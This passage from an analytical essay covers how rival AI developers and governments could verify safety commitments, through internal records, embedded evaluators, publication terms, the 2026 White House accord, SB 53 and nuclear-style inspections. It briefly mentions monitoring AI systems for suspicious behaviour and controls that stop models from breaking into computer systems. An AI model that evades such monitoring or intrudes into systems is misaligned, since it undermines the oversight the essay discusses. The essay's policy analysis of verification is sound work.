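Anthropic also wants to keep central records of all its critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. A reviewer with access to such records could check the report's claims against what the company did. Anthropic calls this plan a public goal rather than a firm commitment, and a reviewer would still need to know that nobody had kept work out of the records.

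### Evaluators with office badges

Evaluators who work inside a company could see much more than the reader of a report. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged "ongoing, employee-like access", which ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes as offices, access badges and company laptops.

Permanent access makes it harder for a company to stage a good impression for an inspection. It could also help someone notice a breach sooner, which helps sustain restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Anthropic's current delay would be a useful test. An evaluator could check the company's computing records and tell the public whether pretraining had begun, without revealing anything about the next model's design. The answer would be convincing only if the records covered all the computers Anthropic uses, including rented ones.

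Rivals have no legal power to inspect each other, so they depend on what outside evaluators are allowed to publish. Suppose evaluators would find a serious problem at 20% of careful companies and 70% of careless ones. If they are free to report it, a year without bad news should raise a rival's estimate that a company is careful from 50% to 73%. If the company can block bad news, the rival learns nothing from a year without it.

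Companies have legitimate reasons to read an evaluator's report before publication. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace, for example, gave competitors information about the company's progress as well as its risks. One compromise would be to let the company remove trade secrets but not change the conclusions, and to have the evaluators state how much it removed.

A developer can also revoke evaluators' access after an unwelcome finding, and it then stops incurring what Quek calls an installment cost. The promise is therefore more credible if the contract runs for a fixed term and the company has to announce an early termination. Without these terms, evaluators who rely on the company for access or income might soften their criticism.

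A regulator's interest could make companies more guarded with evaluators. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) relays a CBS report that the FTC also planned to request information from METR, an evaluator. If the FTC does so, developers might worry that anything they show an evaluator could end up in a lawsuit.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and executives from Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI signed a voluntary agreement at the White House. It is formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The companies promised to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, with particular attention to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical threats.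 They also promised to stop models from breaking into computer systems and to give an internal team the power to check that these controls work. The agreement also covers external auditors and board oversight.

ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported that Trump, when asked whether the agreement was binding, said it was "morally" binding. The agreement itself imposes no fine on a company that breaks it, but if the company falsely advertised that it was complying, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive.

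A rival could learn little about any one company from its signature, because careful and careless developers both had good reason to accept an invitation from the president. Refusing publicly might have hurt a company more than signing. A rival could learn more from how each company carries out the agreement. It could confirm that a developer had hired an external auditor, and perhaps judge that auditor's reputation, but it could not see whether an internal team had ever stopped a training run.

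### Checks that stop at the border

These checks would reassure a foreign government less than they reassure an American competitor. A Chinese official can read the published frameworks but cannot demand the redacted passages. California may share its confidential incident reports with the federal government, and the official might assume that American agencies also hear privately from the evaluators.

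SB 53 also leaves out much of what a foreign state fears most. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. A developer could therefore follow its framework fully while the Pentagon used its model to plan an attack.

Inspectors from the other country would be more convincing, but they might learn enough to copy a model or find its weaknesses. Brundage points out that nuclear powers faced a similar problem and eventually let their adversaries inspect weapons facilities. International inspectors also visit chemical factories under rules that protect commercial secrets. These precedents are encouraging, though missiles and chemical tanks are easier to count than copies of software. Brundage would also track advanced chips and large data centres,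 because a government that could hide a major project would remain under suspicion even after its declared projects passed inspection.

He recommends starting with trials, as the United States and the Soviet Union did. In their Joint Verification Experiment, scientists from both countries tested ways of detecting underground nuclear explosions. In a comparable AI trial, inspectors could try to determine, without seeing a model's weights, whether a data centre is training a new model or serving customers. If they succeeded, a Chinese official could check a delay like Anthropic's without relying on the company or on American evaluators.
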